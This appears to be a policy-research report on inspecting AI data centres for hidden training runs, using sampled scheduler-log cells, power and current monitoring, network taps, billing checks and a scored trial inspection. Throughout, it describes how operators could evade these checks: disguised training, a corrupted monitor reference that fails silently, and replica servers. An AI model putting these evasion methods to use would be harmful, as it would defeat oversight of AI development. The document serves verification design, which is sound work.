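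If the operator refuses to open a selected record, the inspector should count it as false unless the operator offers an adequate substitute. Otherwise the operator could hide a false record by refusing to open it. The same rule should apply if the operator abandons the exchange of random numbers after seeing the inspector's number.

Suppose that a fraction p of the records are false. Each draw finds a true record with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one false record in k draws is

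1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether the log has a million records or a billion.

For a short log, the inspector should use the exact formula for drawing without repeats. If m of N records are false, the chance is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from N. Xia and colleagues calculate that 10 draws from 200 records will find a single false one only 5 percent of the time. With five false records the chance rises to 23 percent, and with ten to 41 percent.

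### Drawing hours instead of rows

An operator with something to hide would probably falsify very few rows. Suppose that only one row in a million is false, and that it misstates the size of the 20-day job, which used a third of the facility's accelerator-hours for the month. A random sample of 3,200 rows would have a 0.32 percent chance of including that row. To have a 95 percent chance, the inspector would have to open 950,000 rows.

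The solution is to select accelerator-hours. The example facility's month has 11,796,480 cells, each covering one accelerator for one hour. The operator seals a numbered inventory in advance, and the agreed program draws numbers from 1 to 11,796,480. If it draws 5,000,000, the cell is accelerator 6,945 in hour 320, which is the first accelerator on the 869th node from 07:00 to 08:00 on September 14. The operator must then produce the sealed record that covers this cell, whether it shows a job, idle time or a repair, and prove that the record is true.

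Each job's chance of selection is now proportional to its size, so a third of the draws should fall on the 20-day job. If 5 percent of the cells are false, 60 draws have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Drawing cells also helps to detect missing records, because if the operator deleted a job or never logged it, they will have no true record to show when a draw falls on one of its cells.

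The table shows how many draws the inspector needs for a 95 percent chance of finding a hidden run at the example facility, assuming they can recognise every false cell.

| Hidden run | Share of cells that are false | Total draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2,880,000 accelerator-hours over six months | 4.1% | 73 |
| 10^24 FLOP (702,000 accelerator-hours) over six months | 1.0% | 301 |
| 10^25 FLOP (7.02 million accelerator-hours) over three years | 1.7% | 180 |

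The last row amounts to only five draws a month. Slowing down a run of fixed size doesn't help the operator much. Spreading the run over twice as long lowers the share of false cells, so the inspector needs about twice as many draws in total, but also has twice as many months in which to make them. No source appears to have proposed or tested drawing cells from a scheduler log, so these figures are only arithmetic.

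The loss of privacy mainly affects large customers, since their jobs come up repeatedly. The operator can reduce it by opening only what the check requires. Evidence about one accelerator for one hour reveals much less than a month of measurements, and the customer's name is usually irrelevant.

The inspector could add extra draws from suspicious categories. Suppose half of the facility's out-of-service hours are false, or 1.25 percent of all cells. Sixty draws from the whole facility would find at least one false cell 53 percent of the time, while five draws from the out-of-service hours alone would find one 97 percent of the time. But an operator who knew about the extra draws could put the false cells elsewhere. Xia and colleagues had mixed results when they directed more checks at unusual-looking training steps. Across three test runs, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with an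 altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps that the trainer had skipped. For two kinds of learning-rate change, the method reduced auditing time by 49 and 67 percent. When all the skipped steps fell outside the unusual group, it took 38 percent longer than random selection. The inspector should therefore always keep some draws from the whole facility.

The chance of catching a false cell also depends on how well the inspector can check the cells they open. If a fraction p of the cells are false and a check exposes a false cell with probability q, the chance of exposing at least one in k draws is 1 − (1 − pq)^k. With 5 percent of cells false and q = 0.5, 60 draws give a 78 percent chance, and the inspector needs 119 draws to reach 95 percent. If the only evidence is the log itself, q is zero and the inspector can't expose a false cell with any number of draws.

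Even this formula overstates the chance of catching the operator when all the false cells belong to one large job. It treats each check as an independent chance, but a cover story that satisfies the inspector for one of the job's cells may satisfy them for the rest. Checking another cell from that job helps only if the inspector can compare it with a separate physical measurement.

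## Checking the log against the hardware

A sealed log can be complete, unaltered and still false, because the operator writes the entries. If the scheduler records that the 20-day job used 4,096 accelerators when it used 8,192, the inspector can detect the false entry only with evidence that doesn't come from the operator, such as the inspector's own count of the machines or measurement of their power draw.

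### Four kinds of false entry

An operator can falsify the log in four ways:

- Omitted work: a job ran, but the log lists its accelerators as idle or under repair.
- False label: the log gives a job's size and times correctly, but the operator describes training as something else, such as inference.
- Understated size: the log gives a job fewer accelerators or hours than it used.
- Missing machines: the job ran on accelerators that are in neither the log nor the inventory.

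An operator that understates a job's hours has to account for the remaining hours. It can log them as idle, which omits work, or attribute them to invented jobs, which creates false labels. The checks for omitted work and false labels therefore also apply to understated jobs.

The inspector can't find machines by doing arithmetic on the log if the log omits them, so the inspection should start with the hardware inventory.

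### Counting the machines

For chip exports, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of devices with the operator's equipment database. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective and video inspection as only moderately effective, because an operator could stage the scene or fake the video.

An operator can also stage what inspectors see on a physical visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

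The same trick would work against a scheduler log. The operator of the example facility could move 64 servers to a secret site, put replicas in their racks and log the replicas as idle. The servers' 512 accelerators could then train a model at the secret site, while the inventory still matched the stickers and the accounts still balanced.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, look for tampered labels, and check the company's representatives against a list of names received in advance. Because serial numbers can be forged, they suggest a stronger test for some machines, in which the inspector uses a cryptographic key to verify the identity of a powered-on chip. This test takes longer, so it makes sense to use it on a sample. A random check of 100 nodes would include at least one of the 64 replicas about 96 percent of the time. The inspector could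 also time a short calculation on each selected node.

Sampling from the inventory can reveal replicas but not extra machines. To look for extra machines, the inspector has to choose racks on the floor and check that every machine in them is listed in the inventory. Following the power and network cables may also lead to a room that is missing from the floor plan.

A count describes only the day of the visit. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners, between visits, to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This would probably detect servers that had left the country, but not servers that had moved within the same city.

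### Power and false idleness

Suppose the operator omits the 20-day job and logs its 8,192 accelerators as idle. If each draws 600 watts more than it would when idle, the job adds 4.9 megawatts to the facility's load. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying AI agreements, estimates that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. The example facility would therefore draw about 16 megawatts at full load. The hidden job would account for 30 percent of that, which an inspector with a meter on the facility's supply would almost certainly notice.

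Smaller jobs are harder to see. A job using all 384 accelerators in the 48 nodes that belonged to no scheduler in September would add 230 kilowatts, or 1.4 percent of the full load. Changes in the cooling or in other jobs could easily hide that at the main meter. A meter on each rack would be much more sensitive, because a single busy node would draw 4.8 kilowatts more than an idle one. But the inspector would also learn more about each job from rack meters, so the operator will probably resist them.

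The electricity company's records are a poor substitute for on-site meters. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a load of 10 megawatts doesn't distinguish an AI data center from other large users. The inspector would also need the company's cooperation, and an operator can generate its own electricity. An inspector who is allowed inside should therefore meter every supply, including any generators.

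Even an idle accelerator's power draw varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100 GPU in five idle states. It drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on how recently it had been working. Allowing for measurement error widens the range to 41 watts, and an operator could hide some work within it.

Their figures imply that 41 watts could power hidden work equal to 26 percent of the A100's normal capacity. That assumes the chip does its least energy-intensive arithmetic on zeros, which would compute nothing useful. For the language-model calculations they tested, the figure falls to about 5 percent. If the same were true at the example facility, its 947,674 idle hours in September could hide the equivalent of about 47,000 accelerator-hours. That is small compared with the residual of 353,894, so power readings are good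 evidence that idle machines really were idle.

### Why busy machines provide cover

Power readings are much less useful when the log correctly lists a machine as busy but gives a false account of its work. Training and inference can both use a lot of power, so a total that fits one may also fit the other.

An inspector also can't tell from the total energy how much computation took place. In tests of one basic calculation, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by a factor of 1.9 with the data. An inspector who sees only the total has to allow for the most energy-intensive version of the declared work. A cheating operator can run a lower-energy version and use the remaining energy for hidden work.

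They calculate the most hidden work that a power reading would fail to rule out. If h is the share of a machine's capacity that the declared work uses, the hidden work, as a share of that capacity, is at most the smaller of

(h × (r_hi − r_lo) + e) ÷ r_cov and (1 − h) × γ

Here r_hi and r_lo are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_cov is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The uncertainty in idle power, spread over every operation the machine could have performed, is e, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs. The first expression measures spare energy and the second measures spare time. As declared work increases, the operator has more spare energy for hidden work but less spare time to do it.

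For an A100 doing declared work in 16-bit arithmetic, r_hi is 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), r_lo is 1.10, r_cov is 0.51 and e is about 0.13. Hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic can run twice as fast, so γ is 2. The two limits meet when the declared work uses 42 percent of the machine's time. In this worst case, the remaining 58 percent, at double speed, is enough for hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full 16-bit capacity, and the meter can't rule that out.

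The worst case may not be achievable, because it assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the idle power all favour the operator at once. But the problem also appeared in tests with real workloads. The researchers ran pairs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without, and the hidden work equalled up to 41 percent of the machine's capacity.

An inspector can lower the limit from 1.16 to 0.34 by re-running the declared work on a trusted machine to measure how much energy it should take. If the inspector can also assume that the hidden work resembles the language-model calculations the researchers tested, and that the chip never cools to its lowest idle power, the limit falls to 0.059. But the re-run helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. The researchers say that no method for establishing that speed is ready to use, and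 that without it the limit stays at about 1.

Most of these measurements come from one A100, with energy read from a counter on the chip instead of an external meter. They don't come with a formula for a whole facility, because the operator could choose how to spread the declared work over many machines.

### Built-in telemetry

How a machine's activity changes over time may reveal more than its total energy use. Training repeats a cycle of making a prediction, calculating how to improve the model and updating it, while inference involves only making predictions. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much computation.

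In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari tried to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, using machines with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. When they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data, it still classified undisguised work on that model with more than 99 percent accuracy.

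They then spent five rounds trying to defeat the classifier. In each round they invented new ways to disguise training, tested them, and retrained the classifier on the results. In the last round, the evader could study how the classifier worked, and some disguises escaped an earlier version up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on other disguises from that round, the classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of the ones it hadn't seen. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several GPUs.

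False alarms could be a problem in a busy data center. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the jobs that weren't training, so at the same rate 10,000 such jobs would produce about 300 false alarms.

The more serious weakness is that the readings come from software on the operator's own machine. An operator could report invented numbers, or replay readings from permitted work while training a model. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would need protected hardware to read the values, sign them and check that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Until such hardware exists, built-in telemetry is better suited to a cloud company checking its customers than to an inspector checking the company.

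They describe the readings as privacy-preserving because they don't contain code, data or model weights. But Tang and colleagues identified neural network designs from similar readings in the MIT data, so an operator may not be reassured.

### An external current probe

An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the electric current outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle GPU.

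The classifier first decided whether a recording showed AI work, and then whether that work was training or inference. It was 97 percent accurate on models that weren't in its training data. Most of the useful information was in slow changes in the current, and reducing the sampling rate 256-fold made little difference.

Another 680 recordings captured training in four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. When the classifier was trained on three disguises and tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the four disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the hardest one. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in current during a model update raised this to at least 98 percent.

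These results are encouraging because the operator can't change the reading without changing the work, and changing the work makes training slower. But they cover only four disguises, and an operator with a large budget might try many others. The probe also has to be attached to the machine, and the inspector has to make sure nobody interferes with it afterwards.

### Matching the current to the declared work

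Both classifiers learn what training looks like, so they may fail when an operator disguises it in a new way. Kimpson instead tested whether the current matches the work that the operator declared. The inspector records the GPU's current during each kind of permitted work and fits a statistical model to those recordings. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different, whether or not it looks like training.

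This approach works well with a redacted log because the log records which job held which accelerator at a given time, and inspectors can use the job's code to find the right recording without learning the customer's name. If the operator invents an inference job to hide a training run, the measured current has to look like what that particular inference job would draw.

Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200. The declared work was idling and two stages of inference, reading prompts and generating answers. He also recorded undisguised training, training hidden in five different ways, and non-AI work. The monitor examined the current in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training. In a longer test, he hid 188 episodes of training within declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

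The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the test provides little evidence about how often the monitor would interrupt an honest inference service.

The method depends on the quality of the original recordings, called the reference. Kimpson found that a bad reference can cause two very different kinds of failure. In one, which he calls a loud failure, the inspector can see immediately that something is wrong. For example, when he left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time.

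A corrupted reference can make the monitor fail without any visible sign. The inspector uses part of the reference to set the alarm threshold, at a level that only 5 percent of the windows in that part exceed. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, some of those windows contain training, which raises the threshold. Kimpson added 18 windows (a minute and a half) of training to 340 windows of declared work. The monitor then completely missed the hidden training run that was hardest to detect, and it appeared to be working normally because the higher threshold also made false alarms less likely.

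Training in the other part of the reference, which defines normal work, has a similar effect. When training made up 7 percent of that part, the monitor stopped flagging one ordinary kind of training altogether.

An inspector can test the monitor by running known training and checking that it triggers an alarm. The test has to resemble the training that an operator would try to hide. A test with undisguised training would catch a badly broken monitor, but in the example with 18 added windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so such a test would have given false reassurance. The inspector also has to control the machine while recording the reference, and to record on several days. In a rough check with short references from single days, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same kind of declared work on other days.

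An alarm shows only that the GPU was doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during ordinary non-AI work, because that work wasn't in the reference. A new customer or a software update could also set it off, so the inspector should treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions.

### From one GPU to a cluster

The two experiments with external probes each used a single GPU, while the example facility has 16,384. Kimpson's language model had 168 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the 216 billion that an inspector might estimate for the 20-day job. Nobody knows how well these results would apply to a cluster where thousands of chips work on one model and wait for one another.

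False alarms would also increase with the number of GPUs. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is very good for one GPU, but at that rate, 16,384 GPUs would produce about 1,900 an hour. The inspector could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once in the same job. That would help detect a large hidden run but might miss a run spread across small jobs.

The amount of data is less of an obstacle. At ten million samples a second and two bytes a sample, 16,384 probes would produce about 330 gigabytes a second. Sampling 256 times more slowly, which Gargiulo and Kulp found nearly as accurate, would cut this to 1.3 gigabytes a second. A sealed box beside each machine could reduce it further by sending only a score, which would also protect the operator's secrets.

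The inspector may not need a probe on every accelerator. With probes on 183 accelerators chosen at random, the inspector would have a 95 percent chance of covering at least one of the 267 needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in three years. The operator must not know which machines have probes, or it will use the others. The inspector might hide this by putting identical boxes on every node and leaving most of them empty, though nobody appears to have tested this. The probes also have to be running before the inspector draws a random hour from the sealed log, because that hour has already passed.

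Inspectors can also look for training at the facility's main power meter. During each step of a large training run, the accelerators compute together and then exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues built a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of simulated power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A meter that takes two readings a second would be fast enough.

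The detector withstood seven of the eight methods tested for disguising the rhythm. The eighth varied the amount of work in each step. Its strongest version hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87 percent of the runs over a full day. In a small real experiment, the disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same standard. A cheating operator would therefore need far more accelerator-hours, which would make the run easier to find in the accounts.

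But the simulation suits an inspector looking for one dominant training run in a facility that claims to be doing mostly inference. The hidden run used 90 percent of the AI power in the main tests and at least 20 percent in every test, while a run on 267 accelerators would use less than 2 percent of the power at the example facility. If the operator declared the 20-day job as training, that job would also produce a strong regular cycle of its own. Other equipment with a regular cycle can trigger the detector too.

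### Recording all the traffic

An inspector could also check the traffic in and out of the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes network taps on every cable that carries data between the cluster and the outside world. The taps would hash the traffic as it passes, and the inspector would receive only the hashes and their timestamps. The operator would have to keep the original data.

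Later, the inspector would choose some of the hashes, and the operator would have to produce the matching data. A separate secure facility would repeat the computation to check that the recorded inputs led to the recorded outputs, without showing either to the inspector. Although an operator can quickly write a false log entry, it can't invent a week of customer requests to match hashes the inspector already has.

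The hashes don't show which job produced the traffic. The scheduler log could provide that information, acting as an index to the evidence. The inspector wouldn't have to trust the index, because a false entry would lead to the wrong traffic, or to none. Suppose a random draw selects accelerator 6,945 between 07:00 and 08:00 on September 14, and the log says that it was part of an inference service. The check could work as follows:

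1. The inspector selects hashes from that hour.
2. The operator produces the matching traffic and identifies the requests and answers that the accelerator handled.
3. The secure facility repeats some of the requests and compares the answers.
4. The inspector estimates how much computation the requests needed, and whether it was enough to keep the accelerator busy for the hour.
5. The inspector marks the requests as used, so that the operator can't offer them again to explain another accelerator.

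Without the last step, an operator with one real inference service could use the same customer requests to explain dozens of machines that were secretly training. The inspector should also look for traffic that doesn't belong to any job in the log, since it may come from omitted work.

The taps are less useful for monitoring training. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the heavy traffic in a training run stays on the internal network. The outside traffic may be little more than a dataset arriving and a finished model leaving, and a job that generates data for the operator's own use can look much the same.

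The proposal therefore aims to stop an operator from secretly taking the results of hidden work out of the data center. This requires a tap on every cable leaving the data center. A model with 216 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 432 gigabytes and could be sent through one untapped 100-gigabit-per-second cable in about 35 seconds. The proposal also assumes that physical monitoring of the site keeps traffic from bypassing the taps, and an inspector would have to stop people from carrying the model out on a disk.

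Taps on the internal network could record training more directly, and the researchers say they are working on that. Their current proposal is an untested design for a device. They estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The checks in the secure facility are a separate problem, partly because repeating an AI computation doesn't always give exactly the same result.

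### Bills and interviews

People other than the operator may hold some of the best evidence. If customer C-7f3a91e2 rented the accelerators for the 20-day job at $2 per accelerator-hour, it should have a bill for about $7.9 million. If the operator halved the job's accelerator-hours in the log, the log will not account for about $3.9 million of that bill.

The inspector should get the number of hours billed from the customer, because the operator could alter its own record to match the log. Since the log hides customers' names, the two sides could appoint an accountant who knows the names, writes to a random selection of customers, and gives the inspector only each account code and the hours billed. The operator shouldn't know in advance which customers the accountant will contact. Financial auditors confirm bank balances in much the same way.

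Bills are most useful for finding omitted or understated jobs. They help little with false labels, since a customer may pay the same price for training and inference. Like job receipts, they fail if the customer colludes with the operator or the operator ran the job for itself.

Interviews can cover some of these gaps. Engineers remember large jobs, particularly ones that went wrong. According to the log, job 48213 failed at 13:00 on September 5, so somebody probably received an alert, examined the failed node and restarted the work. The inspector could interview two or three of the staff separately and ask what happened that afternoon. They can answer questions about a time and a group of machines without naming the customer. If the operator invented a job on 4,096 accelerators, it would also have to invent the problems such a job normally causes and teach everyone the same story.

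Kimpson and colleagues point out that interviews depend on trusting the operator's staff. Employees may be loyal, frightened or well rehearsed. Honest people also forget details, so a failure to remember is weak evidence of cheating. An interview is more useful when it gives the inspector something physical to check, such as the location of a room or the date when a group of servers left the building.

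### Which check exposes which falsehood

The table separates understated jobs according to how the operator explains the leftover hours.

| Falsehood | Most useful check | How the check can fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines missing from the inventory | Choose racks on the floor and look for their machines in the inventory | The machines are at an undeclared site | Serial-number checks are an established method in export control |
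| Dummy servers listed as real | Have random chips prove their identity or run a calculation | The operator brings in real servers for the visit | The Super Micro indictment alleges that dummies were used in an inspection |
| Omitted work, with its machines logged as idle or under repair | Power meters on racks | A small amount of work fits within normal variation in idle power | Measurements of idle power on an A100 |
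| Understated size, with the rest logged as idle | Power meters on racks, and the customer's bill | The customer colludes, and the hidden part is small | No published test on a scheduler log |
| Understated size, with invented jobs covering the rest | The customer's bill, current probes and interviews | The operator ran the job for itself and corrupted the reference | Current probes tested on one H200 |
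| Training labelled as inference | Current probes matched to declared work, supported by network taps | Training in the reference makes the monitor fail silently | Current probes tested on one H200; the taps are only a design |

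## Running and scoring a trial inspection

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which inspectors combined these checks to examine workload records, redacted or not, at an AI data center. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would let the data centers reopen.

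Baker and colleagues say the field needs pilot programs and suggest that companies volunteer for them or work with government AI safety institutes. A first trial should be modest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale for AI audits, whose designers called the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception.

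### Precedents for reading records

The closest precedent is the monitoring of a supercomputer that an American company sold to the China Meteorological Administration. The US export licence required a US citizen to check the machine's job logs. The Next Platform, a computing news site, published the recollections of the man who did it, Mr Christidis. The log recorded each program's run time and file name, among other things, and his findings went into quarterly reports on whether the machine was doing only weather forecasting. He pointed out that nobody simulating a nuclear explosion would reveal it in the file name.

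His experience is a good argument for hiding job names from inspectors, since a name can reveal an honest customer's project without helping to catch a careful cheat. His recollections alone can't show whether he would have caught a disguised program.

Other checks on exported supercomputers established much less. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, a summary from the US Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department had to verify 390 high-performance computers exported in fiscal year 1998 and had completed 104 of the checks. The department called all 104 "favorable", meaning that someone had seen the computer on site and nothing was inconsistent with the licence. An official can see a computer without learning what it has been running, so a trial should define its verdicts more carefully.

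In October 1995, experts from five US agencies voted against exporting a Cray supercomputer to a secret site in Israel because the site was off limits and they couldn't verify how the machine would be used. Israel got it anyway, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. An agreement should therefore specify what happens if an operator refuses access.

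Arms control has more developed rules for protecting secrets. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter. But no state requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so these rules have mostly been tested in exercises.

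Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) read the logs of monitoring devices at nuclear sites while the facility owner supervises. Baker and colleagues recommend the same approach for sensors in data centers, because sending the readings off-site could create security problems. They would also follow the IAEA in letting the owner examine a random sample of the inspectors' devices for hidden functions.

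The UK–Norway Initiative is a useful model for a trial. In 2009, the two countries practised verifying the dismantlement of a mock nuclear weapon, with Norway playing the state that owned it and the UK playing the inspector. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, so they could rehearse giving inspectors access while protecting secrets, without involving any real weapon secrets. A trial at a data centre could use invented violations on real machines.

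### A trial in eight steps

Suppose the example facility hosts a 30-day trial. The operator's log team keeps and redacts the records, and the inspectors examine them. A cheating team plants false entries, and a privacy team tries to identify customers and models from the redacted copy. A referee accepted by both sides keeps the answers and the scores. Avellar and Grunewald would give accredited auditors a similar role in checking chip exports. No accreditation system exists yet, so the two sides would have to agree on a university or an accounting firm to act as referee.

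1. Agree the question. The operator and the inspectors choose something specific, such as "Could this facility have hidden a training run of 10^24 FLOP this month?" They also sign the redaction table, an allowance for errors and a template for the final report. The referee writes down the pass marks.
2. Seal the log. For 30 days, the operator sends the inspectors a root every five minutes. Meanwhile, the cheating team runs 20 jobs and arranges for the scheduler to write false entries about them. It gives the referee a list of these entries.
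3. Prepare the redacted copy. The log team does this without knowing which entries are false. The privacy team then attacks the copy, and the operator corrects any serious leak.
4. Read the copy. The inspectors check it against the sealed log and study it in a supervised reading room for three days.
5. Do the account. The inspectors account for the month's accelerator-hours from the redacted copy. The operator's own auditors do the same from the full log, and the referee compares the results.
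6. Open random cells. The two sides generate random numbers together to select accelerator-hours. The log team supplies evidence for the true entries, and the cheating team supplies cover stories for the false ones.
7. Resolve discrepancies. The operator answers the inspectors' questions, disclosing more only when a simpler answer fails. The inspectors then give the referee a final verdict on each entry.
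8. Agree the report. The referee reveals the list of false entries and drafts the report. Each side may object only to material that the template doesn't allow.

The cheating team has to plant its false entries before the operator seals the log. Otherwise the hashes wouldn't match, and the trial would test only whether the inspectors can run a hash check. The team also has to run real jobs on the cluster, so that the inspectors have a chance to notice power use that contradicts the log. It can run them under its own accounts to avoid causing errors in customers' bills.

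The inspectors should know that there may be false entries but not how many, or they will keep looking until they find that many. Some trials should have no false entries.

Random draws alone would be a poor test of how well the inspectors judge evidence. If each planted job holds 64 accelerators for a day, the 20 jobs together use 30,720 accelerator-hours, or 0.26 percent of the month's total, and 300 random draws would have only a 54 percent chance of including any of them. The referee should therefore mix one cell from each planted job into the random selection. The chance of drawing a false cell can be calculated, so the trial needs to measure whether the inspectors recognise one when they see it.

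The final report template should allow the question, the account's totals if they passed the leakage test, the number of cells opened, and the number of discrepancies of each kind. It should exclude customer codes and the sizes and dates of individual jobs. Baker and colleagues note that the most protective output is a bare yes or no on compliance. That might suit a real inspection, but other inspectors would learn almost nothing from a trial if the report said only "pass".

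### When the records disagree

Most discrepancies will probably be innocent, and their size often helps to show whether an explanation is plausible.

- Clock drift: if a node's clock is 90 seconds fast, a job may appear to start at an impossible time. For a job on 4,096 accelerators, the error is only 102 accelerator-hours, so drift can't explain a missing week. It should also shift every job on that node by a similar amount.
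- A crash: if the scheduler crashes and records the end of the same job six hours late, the log overstates the job by 24,576 accelerator-hours. A power meter should show when the work really stopped.
- A late correction: an honest operator should have something written at the time, such as an alert or a repair ticket. A correction that arrives only after the inspectors ask about a record deserves more suspicion.
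- A memory error: a stray change to one bit could make a hash fail. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to about 30 such errors per billion hours of a device's operation. Even if the log server contained a thousand of these devices, it would suffer one error about every four years. An operator that blamed memory errors every month would not be believable.

These cases matter because a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was an accident or fraud. Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught and the penalty that follows, and an operator that can always blame a malfunction faces little penalty. But if inspectors treat every fault as cheating, false accusations could destroy the agreement. The mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war show how damaging overconfidence about ambiguous evidence can be.

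The two sides therefore need a procedure that always produces a verdict. A trial could adapt the staged responses that Baker and colleagues suggest, as follows. The deadlines are examples.

| Stage | What the operator provides | Who sees it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | A written explanation | Inspectors | 2 days |
| Focused check | Repair tickets, neighbouring records and more cells from the same job or node | Inspectors | 5 days |
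| Staff review | The withheld fields, which an employee who knows the job compares with the declaration | The employee, with both sides supervising | 5 days |
| Direct access | The disputed fields or measurements | One named inspector, in the reading room | 3 days |
| Verdict | Nothing further | Both sides and the referee | 2 days |

For the first stage, Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions of arms control, where experts from each side deal with ambiguities before they become disputes. A focused check can take much more work. The IAEA sometimes responds to an ambiguous finding by remeasuring a facility's whole nuclear inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see a benefit in this expense because it encourages operators to keep careful records. Focused checks could also tempt inspectors to harass an operator or look for secrets, so the agreement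 should limit how many are allowed each month.

The staff review relies on the operator's own employees, who may be loyal to the operator. But an engineer can often recognise a false description without revealing the code to a foreign inspector. The supervisors can sit where they can't see the screen.

An operator may refuse to go beyond a certain stage. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a procedural violation. This suggests three possible verdicts: an honest error, a breach of the duty to keep and explain records, and a breach of the limit on training. Refusal could justify the second verdict but wouldn't prove the third.

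### How much error to allow

No operator could explain every accelerator-hour, so the two sides should agree on an allowance for unexplained hours before the trial. Suppose they choose 0.5 percent of the month's accelerator-hours, or 58,982. If the unexplained hours stay below this figure and show no suspicious pattern, the verdict is honest error. If they exceed it, the operator has breached its duty to keep records.

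September's residual of 353,894 accelerator-hours is six times the allowance. The rest would fit within the allowance only after the operator explained the 48 nodes that belonged to no scheduler and found the missing repair records. No allowance, however large, should cover a block like those 48 nodes.

A dishonest operator could use up the allowance every month, which would give it about 708,000 accelerator-hours in a year, just enough for 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. A yearly allowance of 150,000 accelerator-hours would limit it to about a fifth of that compute.

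Statistics can show what an allowance would permit, but not how much risk a government should accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate rather than the results of technical calculations. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

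### Defining the scores

The referee should publish several scores, because a single overall mark could hide a serious failure.

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted entries that the inspectors' final verdicts call false, divided by all planted entries tested |
| False-alarm rate | True entries that the final verdicts call false, divided by all true entries tested |
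| Leakage | Customer or model facts that the privacy team gets right from the redacted copy, compared with what a second team gets right from public information alone |
| Staff time | Hours worked by the operator, the inspectors and the referee, recorded separately |
| Disruption | Accelerator-hours lost, jobs delayed and days the reading room was in use |

The leakage score includes a second team because some customers are easy to guess even without the logs. If the privacy team names six of 40 customers and a team with only press releases names four, the redacted copy may have exposed only two. Both teams should also report their wrong guesses, since anyone can name a few customers correctly by guessing often enough.

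Questions that the operator answers satisfactorily don't count as false alarms, but they still take staff time. If the inspectors open 320 cells and each cell takes the operator half an hour, the total is 160 hours, or four working weeks for one person. The planted jobs would cost about $61,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour.

The detection and false-alarm rates need to appear together, since an inspector could catch every planted entry by calling everything false. Suppose the inspectors detect 18 of 20 planted entries and wrongly call 6 of 300 true ones false. Three-quarters of their accusations are correct. In a real inspection where only 1 percent of entries are false, 300 random draws would include about three false entries. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, the inspectors would make about three correct accusations and six wrong ones. A 2 percent false-alarm rate would therefore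 be far too high for an agreement between rivals.

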